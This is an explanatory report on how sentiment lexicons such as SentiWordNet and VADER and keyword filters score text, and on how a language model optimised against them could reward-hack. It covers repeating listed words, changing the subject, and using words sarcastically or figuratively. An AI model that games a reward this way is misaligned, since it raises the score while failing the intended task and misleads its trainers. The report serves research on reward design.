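# How sentiment lexicons and keyword scorers can be exploited when a model is optimised against them

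## What word-list scorers are and what it means to optimise against them

Sentiment analysis is the automatic rating of texts by the attitude they express. In one long-standing method, a program looks up the words of a text in a list of positive and negative words and adds up their values. Suppose the list gives "great" and "wonderful" +3 each and "delay" −1. If a traveller writes "Great, another wonderful delay", the message scores +5, which is strongly positive, even though any human reader can see that the traveller is annoyed.

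If the program only rates messages that travellers wrote for their own reasons, this is one mistake among many and may do little harm. But if someone trains a language model and rewards it for whatever the program rates highly, the model can earn the reward through this kind of sarcasm or by writing "great" forty times. Which of these a model learns to do, if any, is an empirical question.

### Lexicons, keywords and the words around them

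The list is a *sentiment lexicon*: it gives each word, or each sense of a word, a positive or negative value. The value stands for the word's *polarity*, meaning whether it expresses a positive or a negative attitude, and how strongly. Whole texts have a polarity too. Mohammad (2020), in *Practical and Ethical Considerations*, explains how little such values claim. The entries record associations rather than meanings. "Dejected" means sad and "failure" does not, but people connect both with sadness, so both go down as sad words. An entry mostly reflects the commonest sense of its word. And the numbers only put words in order: a higher value means a more positive word, but the values have no absolute meaning. (Adding them up, as in the airport example, quietly assumes otherwise.)

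A *lexicon-based scorer* rates a text by combining lexicon values. VADER, a widely used example, has a lexicon of averaged human ratings between −4 and +4 and a handful of rules for context. A *keyword scorer*, such as a profanity filter, is cruder and rewards, penalises or blocks a text depending on whether it contains listed words. *Natural Language Generation Using Reinforcement Learning with External Rewards* (2019) trained a chatbot with a similar penalty for producing any of ten dull stock replies, though its list held whole replies instead of single words. This report calls both types *word-list scorers*. The main alternative is a *learned scorer*, a neural network that gets its standards from labelled texts or human preferences.

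Word lists handle the context of a listed word poorly. A *modifier* changes the force or direction of another word, like "not" in "not great" or "hardly" in "hardly a success". A listed word can also lose its usual sense inside a modifier, as "copper" does in "copper-coloured leaves", which contain no copper. *Figurative language* uses words in a sense other than the literal one. "The contract is a golden cage" is a metaphor, "you can kiss your deposit goodbye" is an idiom, the airport message is irony, and "I laughed so hard I died" is hyperbole. Each of these contains a word that a lexicon might well list, but its listed sentiment is wrong for the sentence. Many linguists doubt that a clean boundary between literal and figurative language exists, but the practical question for a scorer is whether the word contributes to the sentence what the list assumes it does.

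Word-list scorers also misread literal language. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) presents test passages that convey emotions without naming them, and neutral passages for comparison. VADER rated one group of neutral passages differently from the rest because they used vivid technical vocabulary, including words in its lexicon such as "error" and "block", even though nobody in those passages was upset.

### Measuring and optimising

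All this matters less for measurement than one might expect. In *From Tweets to Polls*, O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2010) ran a very simple word-list scorer over a billion Twitter messages from 2008 and 2009. A message counted as positive if it contained any of about 1,600 positive words and negative if it contained any of about 1,200 negative ones, so it could be both. The daily score was the ratio of positive to negative messages on a topic. The list included the noun "will" as a weakly positive word, but the program could not tell the noun from the verb, so thousands of messages counted as positive because they said that something *will* happen.

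And yet the ratio for messages containing "jobs", smoothed over 15 days, correlated at 0.73 with Gallup's poll of economic confidence. Removing "will" and several other problem words from the list made little difference. Presumably people use the verb about as often on good days as on bad ones, so the mistake raises every day's score by about the same amount. O'Connor and colleagues describe a scorer with a high error rate as a noisy instrument whose errors cancel out over many measurements. They add in a footnote that the errors don't cancel if they correlate with what is being measured, for instance if some groups write in dialects that the program handles badly.

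Teodorescu and Mohammad (2023), in *Evaluating Emotion Arcs Across Languages*, compared lexicon scores with human labels, first on single texts and then on averages over groups of texts. The lexicon method was markedly poor on single texts. With groups of only 50 texts, many of the correlations passed 0.9, and with 100 or more they reached the high 0.90s. The researchers had sorted the texts by their human labels before grouping them, which gives a smooth trend that is probably easy to follow, though they also tested less regular patterns. Wahle, Vishnubhotla and colleagues (2025) still make the same distinction in *Affect, Body, Cognition, Demographics, and Emotion*. They consider a neural model more accurate for judging the anger in one utterance, but counting angry words good enough for seeing whether anger on American Twitter rose over a decade.

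Teodorescu and Mohammad suggest that averaging word scores probably works because, when one group of texts expresses more of an emotion than another, its words also have a higher average association with that emotion. This holds when people write without thinking about the word list, but there is no reason to expect it to hold once something pushes the average up directly.

A scorer's error can matter much more when its scores are used to select a text than when they are averaged. A text's score can be written as *s* = *t* + *e*, where *t* is the polarity a careful reader would assign and *e* is the scorer's error. Suppose that *t* and *e* are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error in the average score of 100 texts then has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The highest-scoring of the same 100 texts will have a score of about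 3.5 on average, and half of that, nearly 1.8, is error, because truth and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores. Positive and negative errors mostly cancel in the average, but selecting the highest score favours texts with large positive errors.

That is the mild version, because *e* is random here. A word-list scorer's errors come from particular words in particular constructions, so a model that finds a construction that earns a high score by error can reuse it in every later text. Training on these scores also conflicts with Mohammad's advice that lexicon users never draw inferences about a single sentence from the associations of its words, since a reward for each text is such an inference, repeated many thousands of times.

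### Ways of optimising

An *optimisation target* is the score that someone sets training or search to raise. There are several ways to raise it.

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model, called the *policy*, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of a text's tokens gives the probability of the whole text. During training, the policy repeatedly writes a batch of texts, the scorer returns a number for each, called the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights. This makes token choices from texts that scored better than expected more probable, and choices from texts that scored worse less probable. *Exploring RL-based LLM Training for Formal Language Tasks with Programmed Rewards* (Padula and Soemers, 2024) gives a compact account of the usual algorithm, Proximal Policy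 Optimization, which also discourages large changes in a single step. The word list never has to appear in the model's input, because the rewards are enough to train on.

Left to itself, this loop has a degenerate end point. As *SuperHF* (2023) notes, pure reward maximisation pushes a model to put all its probability on one best-scoring text. The standard remedy is a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving the policy's distribution over texts away from that of the original model. The quantity to maximise becomes

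$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where π is the policy, π₀ the original model, *r*(*x*) the reward for text *x*, and β sets how much drifting costs. The KL divergence is the average, over texts the policy writes, of log(π(*x*)/π₀(*x*)). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the policy that maximises this expression:

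$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big),$$

with *Z* a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In words, the best policy is the original model with every text reweighted by its reward. If β is 0.5, one extra point of reward makes a text e² times as probable relative to its rivals, or about 7.4 times. A text that the original model would never write stays at zero, whatever its score. Padula and Soemers explain the purpose of the penalty as keeping the policy from fooling the reward model with texts unlike any it was built for. But the penalty depends only on how probable a text was to begin with. It contains no term for whether the text means what the reward was supposed to encourage, and a sarcastic complaint is perfectly ordinary English.

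Steering at decoding time doesn't change the model's weights. While the model writes, a second program shifts the probabilities of the next token towards continuations that are likely to score higher. For a word list, the program can simply add a bonus to every listed word.

Search over candidate texts is simpler still. One method draws, for example, a hundred texts from an unchanged model and keeps the one that scores best. Another takes a finished text, swaps words one at a time and keeps each swap that raises the score. The first method can find only the kinds of text the model already writes occasionally. If one text in a hundred exploits a flaw in the scorer, a draw of a hundred contains at least one such text about 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can find texts that the original model would be less likely to produce, because each round of training starts from a model that already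 writes more of what scored well in the previous round.

Any of these can end in *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a research post from an AI company, traces it to the gap between what people want from a model and the necessarily simpler signal they can compute. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, describe the visible symptom as a high reward on the stand-in measure and failure at the intended task. Reward hacking can happen without anyone intending it, because a loop that favours whatever scored well is enough.

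### Why anyone rewards a word list

Word lists still have practical advantages as optimisation targets. A lookup takes very little compute, which matters when a training run has to score a great many texts, and it needs no labelled examples. The same text gets the same score on any computer, and a researcher can open the list to see which words produced it. *Towards Dataset-scale and Feature-oriented Evaluation of Text Summarization* (2024) makes this case for preferring VADER to neural classifiers, while acknowledging that VADER may misjudge phrases and idioms because it scores words individually. That paper used a word list for measurement, as did O’Connor and colleagues, who chose what they called a "transparent, deterministic approach". The speed and transparency carry over to training, but the tolerance for error does not, because it came from averaging.

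Some researchers choose word-list scorers because they are crude. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) trained models with a reward that summed VADER's word values, with a KL penalty towards the original model. Because they knew each word's exact value, they could compare the reward with traces of it in the trained model's internal activity. Padula and Soemers replaced a learned scorer with VADER to check that a programmed reward would work in their set-up at all. Prime Intellect used arbitrary keywords as a hidden reward because it is easy to verify whether a word appears in a text, though this check doesn't establish how the word is used.

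### Three ways to score well and miss the point

A model can raise its score on a word list in at least three ways without writing what its trainers wanted, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The model can repeat listed words. "Great great wonderful great" is worthless as a film review, but it scores well because the scorer doesn't check whether the words form a coherent text. This is a different error from scoring a negative text as positive.

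A model can raise its score by changing the subject. If it is asked to summarise a warehouse fire and rewarded for positive words, it might dwell on the grateful neighbours and the lovely weather. Every word is literal and the passage is cheerful, as the score indicates, but the task was to summarise the fire. Prime Intellect reports something similar from a model that had to write about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward for the word "Tuesday". Its stories seemed to become a different sort of story, one in which a weekday could fit.

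The model can also use listed words non-literally or as modifiers, so that they appear without their listed meaning. The airport message is an invented example with a lexicon. For keywords, Prime Intellect gives "copper-colored leaves" as one way the rewarded word "copper" was worked into the forest stories without disrupting them. This is the only one of the three tricks in which the matched words lack their listed meaning, and it is also the hardest to catch by simple means. A cap on repeated words stops the first trick and a topic check may stop the second, but a fluent, on-topic sentence that uses "wonderful" sarcastically passes both.

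The boundaries are unclear in practice. The same post mentions a "copper key" alongside the leaves, and the key really is made of copper, so at most the plot was changed slightly to include it. Either use adds one to the count of "copper", so we can't tell from a rising count alone which of the two a model has learned to write.

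## How SentiWordNet, VADER and keyword filters turn words into scores

A word-list scorer finds its listed words in a text, gives each one a value and combines the values into a score. SentiWordNet is a very large lexicon with a separate value for each sense of a word, but it has no rules for combining the values. VADER has a smaller lexicon but adds rules about neighbouring words. A keyword filter often gives all its words the same value, so its score depends almost entirely on how it finds them.

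### How SentiWordNet gets its values

WordNet is a database that groups English words into *synsets*, sets of synonyms that share one sense. Each synset has a short definition, called a gloss. SentiWordNet gives each synset three scores between 0 and 1, for how positive, negative and objective (neutral) it is, and the three scores sum to 1. Esuli and Sebastiani (2006), in *SENTIWORDNET*, use the adjective "estimable" as an example. It scores 0.75 positive, 0 negative and 0.25 objective when it means "deserving respect", but is entirely objective when it means "able to be computed or estimated".

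People did not rate these senses one by one. WordNet had about 115,000 synsets at the time, and Esuli and Sebastiani derived all the values from a handful of words:

1. They took 14 words of obvious polarity, such as "nice" and "nasty", and picked out the synsets with the intended sense by hand. (The French city of Nice had to go.) This left 47 positive and 58 negative synsets.
2. They enlarged both sets by following WordNet's links. A link such as "similar to" or "also see" brings a synset into the same set, and a link between antonyms brings it into the opposite one. They did this for zero, two, four and six rounds, which gave four training sets, from small and clean to large and noisy. Another 17,530 synsets with no sign of polarity served as neutral examples.
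3. They trained classifiers on the glosses, assuming that words of similar polarity have similar definitions. Two learning algorithms and four training sets made eight classifiers. Each one asks whether a gloss looks positive and, separately, whether it looks negative. If the answer is yes to both or no to both, the synset counts as objective.
4. All eight classifiers labelled the whole of WordNet, and each synset's scores are its shares of the eight votes.

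The 0.75 for "estimable" means that six of the eight classifiers called it positive. The score measures agreement among classifiers, which may not be the same as how much praise the word expresses, but a program that adds up the scores treats the two as equivalent. Esuli and Sebastiani leave open whether a middling score means that a word is mildly positive or positive only in some uses, though they suspect a mixture of both.

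About three-quarters of the synsets in SentiWordNet scored as fully objective. The average objectivity score is 0.74 for adjectives and 0.94 for nouns, and Esuli and Sebastiani suggest that people express opinions mostly through modifiers ("a disastrous appearance") and less through the nouns being modified. If that is right, much of the sentiment that a scorer picks up comes from modifiers, but the lexicon doesn't record which words they modify.

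Baccianella, Esuli and Sebastiani (2010) revised the method in *SENTIWORDNET 3.0*, which is still the current version according to GitHub's *SentiWordNet* repository. They replaced the plain words in each definition with synsets, using a version of WordNet in which people had marked the sense of the words in the definitions. They also added a random walk over links from every synset that occurs in a definition to the synset it helps define. A term defined by mostly positive words is probably positive too, so the algorithm repeatedly passes positivity along the links until the values settle. It does the same separately for negativity.

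The resulting numbers were far too small to use, with a maximum of 0.0000083 for positivity. Baccianella and colleagues therefore kept only the ranking. They fitted a curve of the form *F*(*x*) = *ax*ᵇ to the scores from the classifiers, where *x* is a synset's rank, and read the final scores off the curve. The objective score is 1 minus the sum of the positive and negative scores.

SentiWordNet 3.0 was tested on a hand-rated sample of about 1,100 synsets. For every pair that human annotators had ranked one above the other, the test checked whether SentiWordNet had the same order. A pair in the wrong order costs one point, a tie costs half a point, and the total is divided by the number of pairs. A perfect ranking gets 0 and a random one about 0.5. Version 3.0 got 0.281 for positivity and 0.231 for negativity, against 0.349 and 0.296 for version 1.0. The comparison between versions is only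 partly reliable, because a program had to carry the human ratings over from one edition of WordNet to the next. The positivity score of 0.281 is equivalent to putting about 28% of the pairs in the wrong order, with no ties. The test covered only dictionary senses, not words used in sentences.

### One word, several senses, one number

Texts consist of words rather than synsets, so a program would have to work out which sense the writer meant before it could look up the right value. This is a hard problem, and many users skip it and combine all the senses of a word into one value. The Natural Language Toolkit (NLTK), a popular Python library, leaves this decision to them. Its SentiWordNet interface, written by Potts (*Source code for nltk.corpus.reader.sentiwordnet*), returns separate scores for each synset.

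Guerini, Gatti and Turchi (2013), in *Sentiment Analysis*, collected the formulas in use and illustrated them with the first five senses of the adjective "cold". The scores below are theirs and appear to come from version 1.0. The descriptions follow the dictionary WordWeb Online, which seems to list the senses in the same order.

| Sense of "cold" | Positive | Negative | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
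| 1. Low in temperature ("a cold beer") | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| 2. Without human warmth ("a cold nod") | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| 3. No longer fresh ("a cold trail") | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Of a colour, giving no sense of warmth | 0.125 | 0.375 | −0.25 |
| 5. Known perfectly ("had her lines cold") | 0.625 | 0 | +0.625 |

The simplest formula uses only the first sense, which in WordNet is the most frequent one, and gives −0.75. A plain average of the five net values gives −1.125/5 = −0.225. A rank-weighted average counts the first sense fully, the second half, the third a third, and so on:

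$$\frac{-0.75-\frac{0.75}{2}+\frac{0}{3}-\frac{0.25}{4}+\frac{0.625}{5}}{1+\frac12+\frac13+\frac14+\frac15}=\frac{-1.0625}{2.283}\approx-0.47$$

Scores for the same word in the same lexicon range from strongly to mildly negative. Some users keep the larger of the positive and negative scores instead of subtracting the negative from the positive, which changes the plain average to −0.375. Guerini and colleagues also tried ranking the senses by strength instead of frequency, on the theory that the emotionally loaded senses may matter most to how a word sounds out of context. With the same weights, that gives about −0.25.

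All of these formulas give "a cold beer" and "a cold man" the same value. Even the first-sense rule, which uses the literal sense of "cold", misjudges the beer, because SentiWordNet rates low temperature as negatively as lack of feeling. A likely reason is the gloss, which in CSC's *WordNet* begins "having a low or inadequate temperature". A classifier that learns polarity from the words in definitions would probably treat "low" and "inadequate" as criticism. If so, the lexicon contains a smaller version of the mistake that word-list scorers make on ordinary text, because a program that counted words helped to build it.

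The code people run may also differ from the published formulas. In a 2013 forum thread, *how to use sentiwordnet*, a user posted sample code from SentiWordNet's website that computes the rank-weighted average correctly and then sorts words into classes such as "positive" and "weak_positive". The class boundaries are muddled, so a word with a value of 0.4 becomes "positive", one with 0.6 becomes "weak_positive", and one with 0.1 gets no label. A reply suggested adding up a word's values as noun, adjective, adverb and verb, but another user found that this gives "good" a value of 1.09 on a scale that should end at 1. The reply's code also computes an "average" for the whole tweet but never divides by the number of words, so the result is a sum that tends to grow with the length of the text.

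Other users start from a ready-made list. Quantargo's *Augmented Sentiword Polarity Table* describes one for the programming language R, in which each word's score is its positive score minus its negative score. The list omits words that score zero, which leaves 20,093 entries. In *SentiWords*, Gatti, Guerini and Turchi (2015) trained a model to predict human ratings of words from the outputs of all the formulas, then used it to rate about 155,000 words. This should produce better values, but each word still has only one value for each part of speech.

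### SO-CAL: percentages, shifts and unreal contexts

In *Lexicon-Based Methods for Sentiment Analysis*, Taboada, Brooke and colleagues (2011) built the Semantic Orientation Calculator (SO-CAL) from dictionaries that give each word a polarity and a strength. SO-CAL adds context rules that adjust these values for intensifiers and negation.

An intensifier changes a word's value by a percentage. Suppose "good" is worth 3 points, "excellent" 5, and "very" adds 25%. Then "very good" is worth 3.75 and "very excellent" 6.25, so the same intensifier adds more to a strong word than to a weak one. Words like "slightly" have negative percentages.

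SO-CAL handles negation by shifting a word's score a fixed distance towards the opposite sign. With a shift of 4 points, "not good" scores 3 − 4 = −1 and "not excellent" scores 5 − 4 = +1. Simply reversing the sign would give "not excellent" −5, as bad as "terrible", although most people would use the phrase for something decent. If "terrible" is −5, the shift gives "not terrible" −1, which seems about right for a phrase that is faint praise at best.

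SO-CAL also ignores sentiment words when a marker such as "should" suggests that what they describe isn't real. In "This should have been a great film", the word "great" adds nothing to the score. Because the rule relies on marker words rather than an understanding of what is real, it can also discard sincere opinions, such as the praise in "You should see this great film".

### VADER's rules and constants

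C.J. Hutto and Eric Gilbert published VADER in 2014 for social media posts. It rates words from −4 to +4, with "good" at 1.9. The details below come from the slightly modified version that NLTK distributes (Hutto, Klein and colleagues, *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*), whose rules are short enough to check line by line.

The program goes through the text word by word. When it meets a word in the lexicon, it takes the word's value and looks back at up to three preceding words, nearest first, skipping any that are themselves in the lexicon. Depending on what it finds, it adjusts the value:

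| What the program finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| A booster ("very", "extremely", "so") | Moves the value 0.293 away from zero |
| A dampener ("slightly", "somewhat", "hardly") | Moves the value 0.293 towards zero |
| A booster or dampener two or three words back | Uses 95% or 90% of its effect |
| A negation ("not", "never", "without", "isn't") | Multiplies the value by −0.74 |
| The sentiment word in capitals, if other words are not | Moves the value 0.733 away from zero |
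| A booster or dampener in capitals, if other words are not | Moves the value another 0.733 away from zero |
| "But" anywhere in the text | Halves all values before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5 |
| Exclamation marks | Adds 0.292 each to the strength of the total, for up to four |
| Question marks | Adds 0.18 each for two or three, and 0.96 in all for four or more |

The program then adds up the values, applies the punctuation rules and squeezes the total *x* into the range between −1 and 1:

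$$\text{score}=\frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2+15}}$$

The result, called the compound score, is the number that most users report. (The program also returns three proportions, for how much of the text is positive, negative and neutral.) A total of 1.9 becomes 1.9/√18.61, or about 0.44. A few short phrases show the rules at work:

| Text | Total before normalisation | Compound score |
|---|---|---|
| good | 1.9 | 0.44 |
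| very good | 1.9 + 0.293 = 2.193 | 0.49 |
| VERY good | 1.9 + 0.293 + 0.733 = 2.926 | 0.60 |
| not good | 1.9 × −0.74 = −1.406 | −0.34 |
| not very good | 2.193 × −0.74 = −1.623 | −0.39 |
| hardly good | 1.9 − 0.293 = 1.607 | 0.38 |
| HARDLY good | 1.9 − 0.293 + 0.733 = 2.34 | 0.52 |

The first four scores look reasonable. "Not very good" scores slightly lower than "not good" because the program applies "very" before "not". In the last two phrases, VADER treats "hardly" as a dampener, like "slightly", so a phrase that most readers would take as a denial still scores clearly positive. Writing "HARDLY" in capitals makes the denial more emphatic to a human reader, but VADER raises the positive score instead, putting the phrase above "very good".

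When VADER detects a single "not", it multiplies the word's score by −0.74, which always reverses the sign and weakens the score, so "not terrible" scores as positive. SO-CAL instead shifts the score by a fixed amount. VADER checks for negation only in the three words before the word it is scoring. In "I do not think this film was any good", the three words before "good" are "film", "was" and "any", so VADER misses the "not" and returns 0.44, the same score as for "good" alone.

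Some of VADER's behaviour is plainly accidental. Phrases like "never so good" can be high praise in English, so if the code finds "never" followed by "so" or "this", it strengthens the sentiment word's value instead of reversing it. But the condition for a "never" three words back is missing a pair of brackets. As a result, "so" or "this" directly before the sentiment word is enough to trigger the bonus, and the program then skips its check for a negation three words back. "Not quite so good" therefore receives two boosters and a 25% bonus, for a total of 3.09 and a compound score of 0.62, which is higher than the score for "VERY good".

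Repeated words cause a different problem. The program finds its place in the text by searching for the first occurrence of the current word, so it scores every later occurrence using the first one's neighbours. In "The food is good but the service is not good", "good" is the only word in the lexicon. The second "good" should count as −1.406, but the program checks the words around the first, finds no negation and gives the second +1.9 as well. After the adjustment for "but", the total is 0.95 + 2.85 = 3.8 and the compound score is 0.70. With the negation applied correctly, it would be about −0.29.

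VADER has fixed values for only seven figurative phrases: "the shit" and "the bomb" (+3 each), "cut the mustard" (+2), "bad ass" (+1.5), "kiss of death" (−1.5), "hand to mouth" and "yeah right" (−2 each). A comment in the code lists ten more as future work, including "break a leg" and "under the weather", but the program doesn't use them.

VADER checks for its seven idioms only when it reaches a lexicon word with at least three words before it, and only if the third word back is not in the lexicon. "Yeah right" is the only idiom for sarcasm, and people often open a message with it, where neither word has three words before it. A sentiment word later in the message might still trigger the check, but the match is case-sensitive, so "Yeah right" with a capital Y is missed.

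### How keyword filters match

A keyword scorer has no values to adjust, so most of its behaviour comes down to what counts as an occurrence of a word.

*Exact matching* splits the text into words and compares each with the list, usually ignoring capitals. Where the program splits the text affects the result. For example, "copper-coloured" matches "copper" if the program splits at hyphens as well as spaces, but not if it splits only at spaces. VADER looks up its lexicon by exact matching. It splits the text at spaces, then removes some kinds of punctuation from the beginning or end of a word. It doesn't remove the hash sign, so "#BAD" counts as neutral, a limitation documented in a note in the code.

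Punctuation can stop VADER from recognising a word. VADER removes up to three exclamation marks from the end of a word, so "good!!!" scores 0.58, but "good!!!!" matches nothing in its lexicon and scores 0. A single word with quotation marks on both sides also matches nothing, so the "great" in *a "great" hotel* adds nothing to the score, whether or not the writer is being ironic.

Exact matching also misses any form of a word that is not on the list, so a filter that lists "kill" lets "killing" through. One remedy is *stemming*, which cuts off common endings so that "kills", "killed" and "killing" all become "kill" before the comparison. Because stemmers use only spelling rules, they sometimes merge barely related words. The widely used Porter stemmer, for example, turns both "universe" and "university" into "univers".

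*Substring matching* looks for the listed letters anywhere in the text. An entry for "kill" catches "killing", "overkill" and "painkiller" without a stemmer, along with some attempts to hide the word inside a longer one. It also catches "skill" and "skillet", because English often repeats the same letter combinations in unrelated words. Shorter entries produce more of these false matches. This is known as the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose residents have had trouble with filters because its name contains an obscenity. A common compromise is to require the match to begin at the start of a word, which excludes "skill" but also misses "overkill".

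Substring matching is fairly safe when the string is unusual. VADER treats a word as a negation if it contains "n't", and few English words do unless they are negative contractions. But the match requires a straight apostrophe, and many phones and word processors insert a curved one. VADER then misses the negation in "isn’t good" and scores the phrase 0.44.

After finding matches, a keyword filter applies a rule to turn them into a decision or a reward. Let *c* be the number of matches and *n* the number of words in the text. The filter can be triggered by any match (*c* ≥ 1), give a reward or penalty proportional to *c*, block the text once *c* passes a threshold, or use the density *c*/*n*. Suppose a 500-word news report quotes one slur. A filter triggered by any match treats the report the same as a page of abuse, while a filter that blocks texts with a density above 1% lets it pass, because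 its density is 0.2%. The density filter would also pass a 500-word text with four slurs (0.8%). Some filters give each word its own number of points, and the only real difference from a lexicon-based scorer is then what the points stand for.

Better matching doesn't prevent errors when a word is used in another sense. In "kill the process if it hangs", a filter that lists "kill" matches the word correctly, even though here it means stopping a program.

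### What the formulas leave out

Matching words and adjusting their scores also doesn't identify whom or what a text describes. Gatti and colleagues give a pair of sentences with almost the same words. In one, a dangerous killer escaped a month ago but was recently arrested, which is good news. In the other, he was arrested a month ago but recently escaped. A scorer that adds up word values gives both the same score. VADER can score them differently because it gives more weight to what follows "but". However, if its lexicon rates "arrested" as more negative than "escaped", the sentence with the good news gets the lower score.

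A correct score here would have to reflect that an arrest is bad for the killer and good for nearly everyone else. None of the formulas above has a term for the person affected, or for the writer's attitude when it differs from the words, as in irony. The table compares the scorers on these and the other points, taking SentiWordNet in its usual form, with one value per word and no added rules.

| What matters for the meaning | SentiWordNet, collapsed to words | SO-CAL | VADER | Keyword filter |
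|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sense | No: the lexicon separates senses, but collapsing merges them | No: a word keeps its dictionary value in every sense | No: one value per word | No |
| Scope of negation | No | Partly: shifts the value of a negated word | Partly: looks back three words and flips the sign | No |
| Intensifiers | No | Yes, by a percentage | Yes, by a fixed amount, with "hardly" as a mild dampener | No |
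| Idiom | Only if the program looks up whole phrases | Only phrases in its dictionaries | Seven phrases, under certain conditions | Only phrases on the list |
| Irony | No | No | Only "yeah right", and not at the start of a message | No |
| Who or what the text describes | No | No | No | No |

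## How the scorers perform on modifiers and figurative language

A scorer that misses a negation or treats a sarcastic remark as literal can still rate most texts correctly. A reviewer who likes a camera usually says so several times, and one misread phrase seldom changes the sign of the total score. How much these errors matter has to be measured, usually by comparing the scores with human ratings of the same texts, given by either the author or a paid annotator.

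### Whole reviews

Taboada and colleagues tested SO-CAL on 5,100 reviews of films, cameras, hotels and other products, half of them positive and half negative. A review counted as correct if its score had the same sign as the reviewer's recommendation. They switched on the program's rules one after another:

| Rules in use | Reviews classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Sum of word values only | 66.0% |
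| Plus negation | 68.4% |
| Plus intensifiers | 71.4% |
| Plus ignoring words in unreal contexts ("should have been great") | 72.7% |
| Plus 50% more weight for negative words | 77.3% |
| Plus less weight for repeated words | 78.7% |

Guessing would get 50%. The designers had tuned the program on 400 of these reviews, but it did about as well on most of the others.

The three context rules together add 6.6 points. The largest single gain, 4.7 points, comes from counting every negative word one and a half times, regardless of context. This corrects for people's preference for positive words even when they are complaining. These texts contained almost twice as many positive words as negative ones, so an unweighted sum comes out too positive.

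Taboada and colleagues put SentiWordNet 3.0 into the same program, with one average value per word, and got 59.0% of reviews right without the rules and 69.0% with them. On 2,400 reviews of cameras, printers and pushchairs, the version without rules recognised only 20.5% of the negative reviews. Its overall accuracy there was 58.4%, so it must have recognised about 96% of the positive ones. These figures imply that a negative score was right about 84% of the time, but a positive score only about 55% of the time. Anyone who used this version to reward positive text would therefore be relying on scores that were only slightly more accurate than chance.

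SO-CAL's extra weight for negative words makes it label too many film reviews negative. It recognised 89% of the negative reviews but only 63% of the positive ones, probably because plot summaries use negative words to describe villains and wars. The paper calls these figures precision, but with equal numbers of each kind of review, they fit the overall accuracy of 76% only if they are shares of reviews recognised. Classifiers trained on film reviews had reached 84% to 90% accuracy on the same collection by 2005, though trained classifiers tend to lose accuracy on other kinds of text.

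Short texts often contain no words from a sentiment lexicon. SO-CAL found none in 54% of a set of news headlines and in 21% of a set of MySpace comments. When it did find some, it was right about 80% of the time, about as often as on long reviews.

### Negation weakens more often than it reverses

Much of the work on context goes back to *Contextual valency shifters*, in which Polanyi and Zaenen (2006) argued that relying on the attitudes of individual words often gives the wrong result, because the surrounding words and the organisation of the text alter their force. They sketched a simple scheme as a proof of concept, and Taboada and colleagues later tested a version in which every listed word is worth +2 or −2, an intensifier adds or removes 1, and a negation reverses the sign. This version classified 75.1% of the reviews correctly, compared with 78.7% for SO-CAL, which uses finer values.

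Reversing a negated word's score may not match how people read negation. Taboada and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to compare negated positive words with negative ones, such as "not good" with "bad", and say which was stronger or whether they were equally strong. SO-CAL's rule of shifting a value by 4 points predicted 45.2% of the answers. Reversal predicted 33.4%, which is no better than guessing at random among the three possible answers.

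The shift rule also works poorly. It turns a mildly positive word (+1) into −3 when negated, which implies that the negated word should sound worse than a word rated −2. When workers compared such pairs, 54% found the −2 word more negative and only 16% the negated one. But the workers agreed only about half the time, so no formula could match their judgments very closely.

They were much clearer about negated negative words. A phrase like "not sleazy" ranked above a positive word in only about 5% of comparisons, mostly when the positive word was among the weakest. The set expression "not bad" is an exception. VADER, by contrast, scores the negation of any word rated below about −2.6 higher than "good".

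In *Sentiment Analysis of Short Informal Texts*, Kiritchenko, Zhu and Mohammad (2014) estimated a separate value for each word when negated, instead of using a formula. They took 1.6 million Twitter messages containing emoticons and labelled those with a smile positive and those with a frown negative. They treated the text from a word like "not" to the next punctuation mark as negated, then calculated one value for each word from the negated text and another from the rest. The value is a logarithm to base 2, so +1 means the word is twice as common in positive messages as in negative ones, after adjusting for the amount of text of each kind.

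| Word | Value when not negated | Value when negated | What reversal would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1.27 | −0.37 | −1.27 |
| good | 1.17 | −1.41 | −1.17 |
| beautiful | 1.11 | 0.22 | −1.11 |
| bad | −1.67 | 0.02 | 1.67 |
| terrible | −1.85 | −0.89 | 1.85 |
| ugly | −0.96 | −0.77 | 0.96 |

Kiritchenko and colleagues measured how negation changed the sentiment of 480 positive and 486 negative words. Negation reversed the sign of 76% of the positive words, but 82% of the negative words stayed negative. In 95% of cases, a negated negative word, such as "not ugly", was less positive than the original word's antonym, "beautiful".

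These values reflect the messages a phrase appears in, which isn't quite the same as its meaning. Someone who tweets that the exam "wasn't terrible" may be unhappy about something else. Too many words are also treated as negated when the writer leaves out punctuation, as people on Twitter do. Negated "beautiful" may be slightly positive because of messages like "isn't she beautiful". Still, the crowd workers, who judged phrases without the surrounding messages, also found that negating a negative word hardly ever produces a positive phrase.

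How a scorer handles negation noticeably affects its results on short texts. Kiritchenko and colleagues scored 2,173 positive and negative tweets by adding up their word values, then measured how often a random positive tweet outscored a random negative one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

| Lexicon | Negation ignored | Values reversed | Separate values when negated |
|---|---|---|---|
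| SentiWordNet 3.0 | 71.5% | 75.2% | not tested |
| Bing Liu's hand-made list | 79.1% | 80.2% | not tested |
| The list from emoticon tweets | 84.5% | 83.2% | 87.1% |

Even crude reversal helped SentiWordNet, but it made the list from tweets slightly worse. SentiWordNet matched at least one word in every tweet, while the hand-made lists matched no words in 12% to 24% of them. This comparison unfairly favoured SentiWordNet, because the organisers of the competition that supplied the tweets had already removed any message without a SentiWordNet sentiment word.

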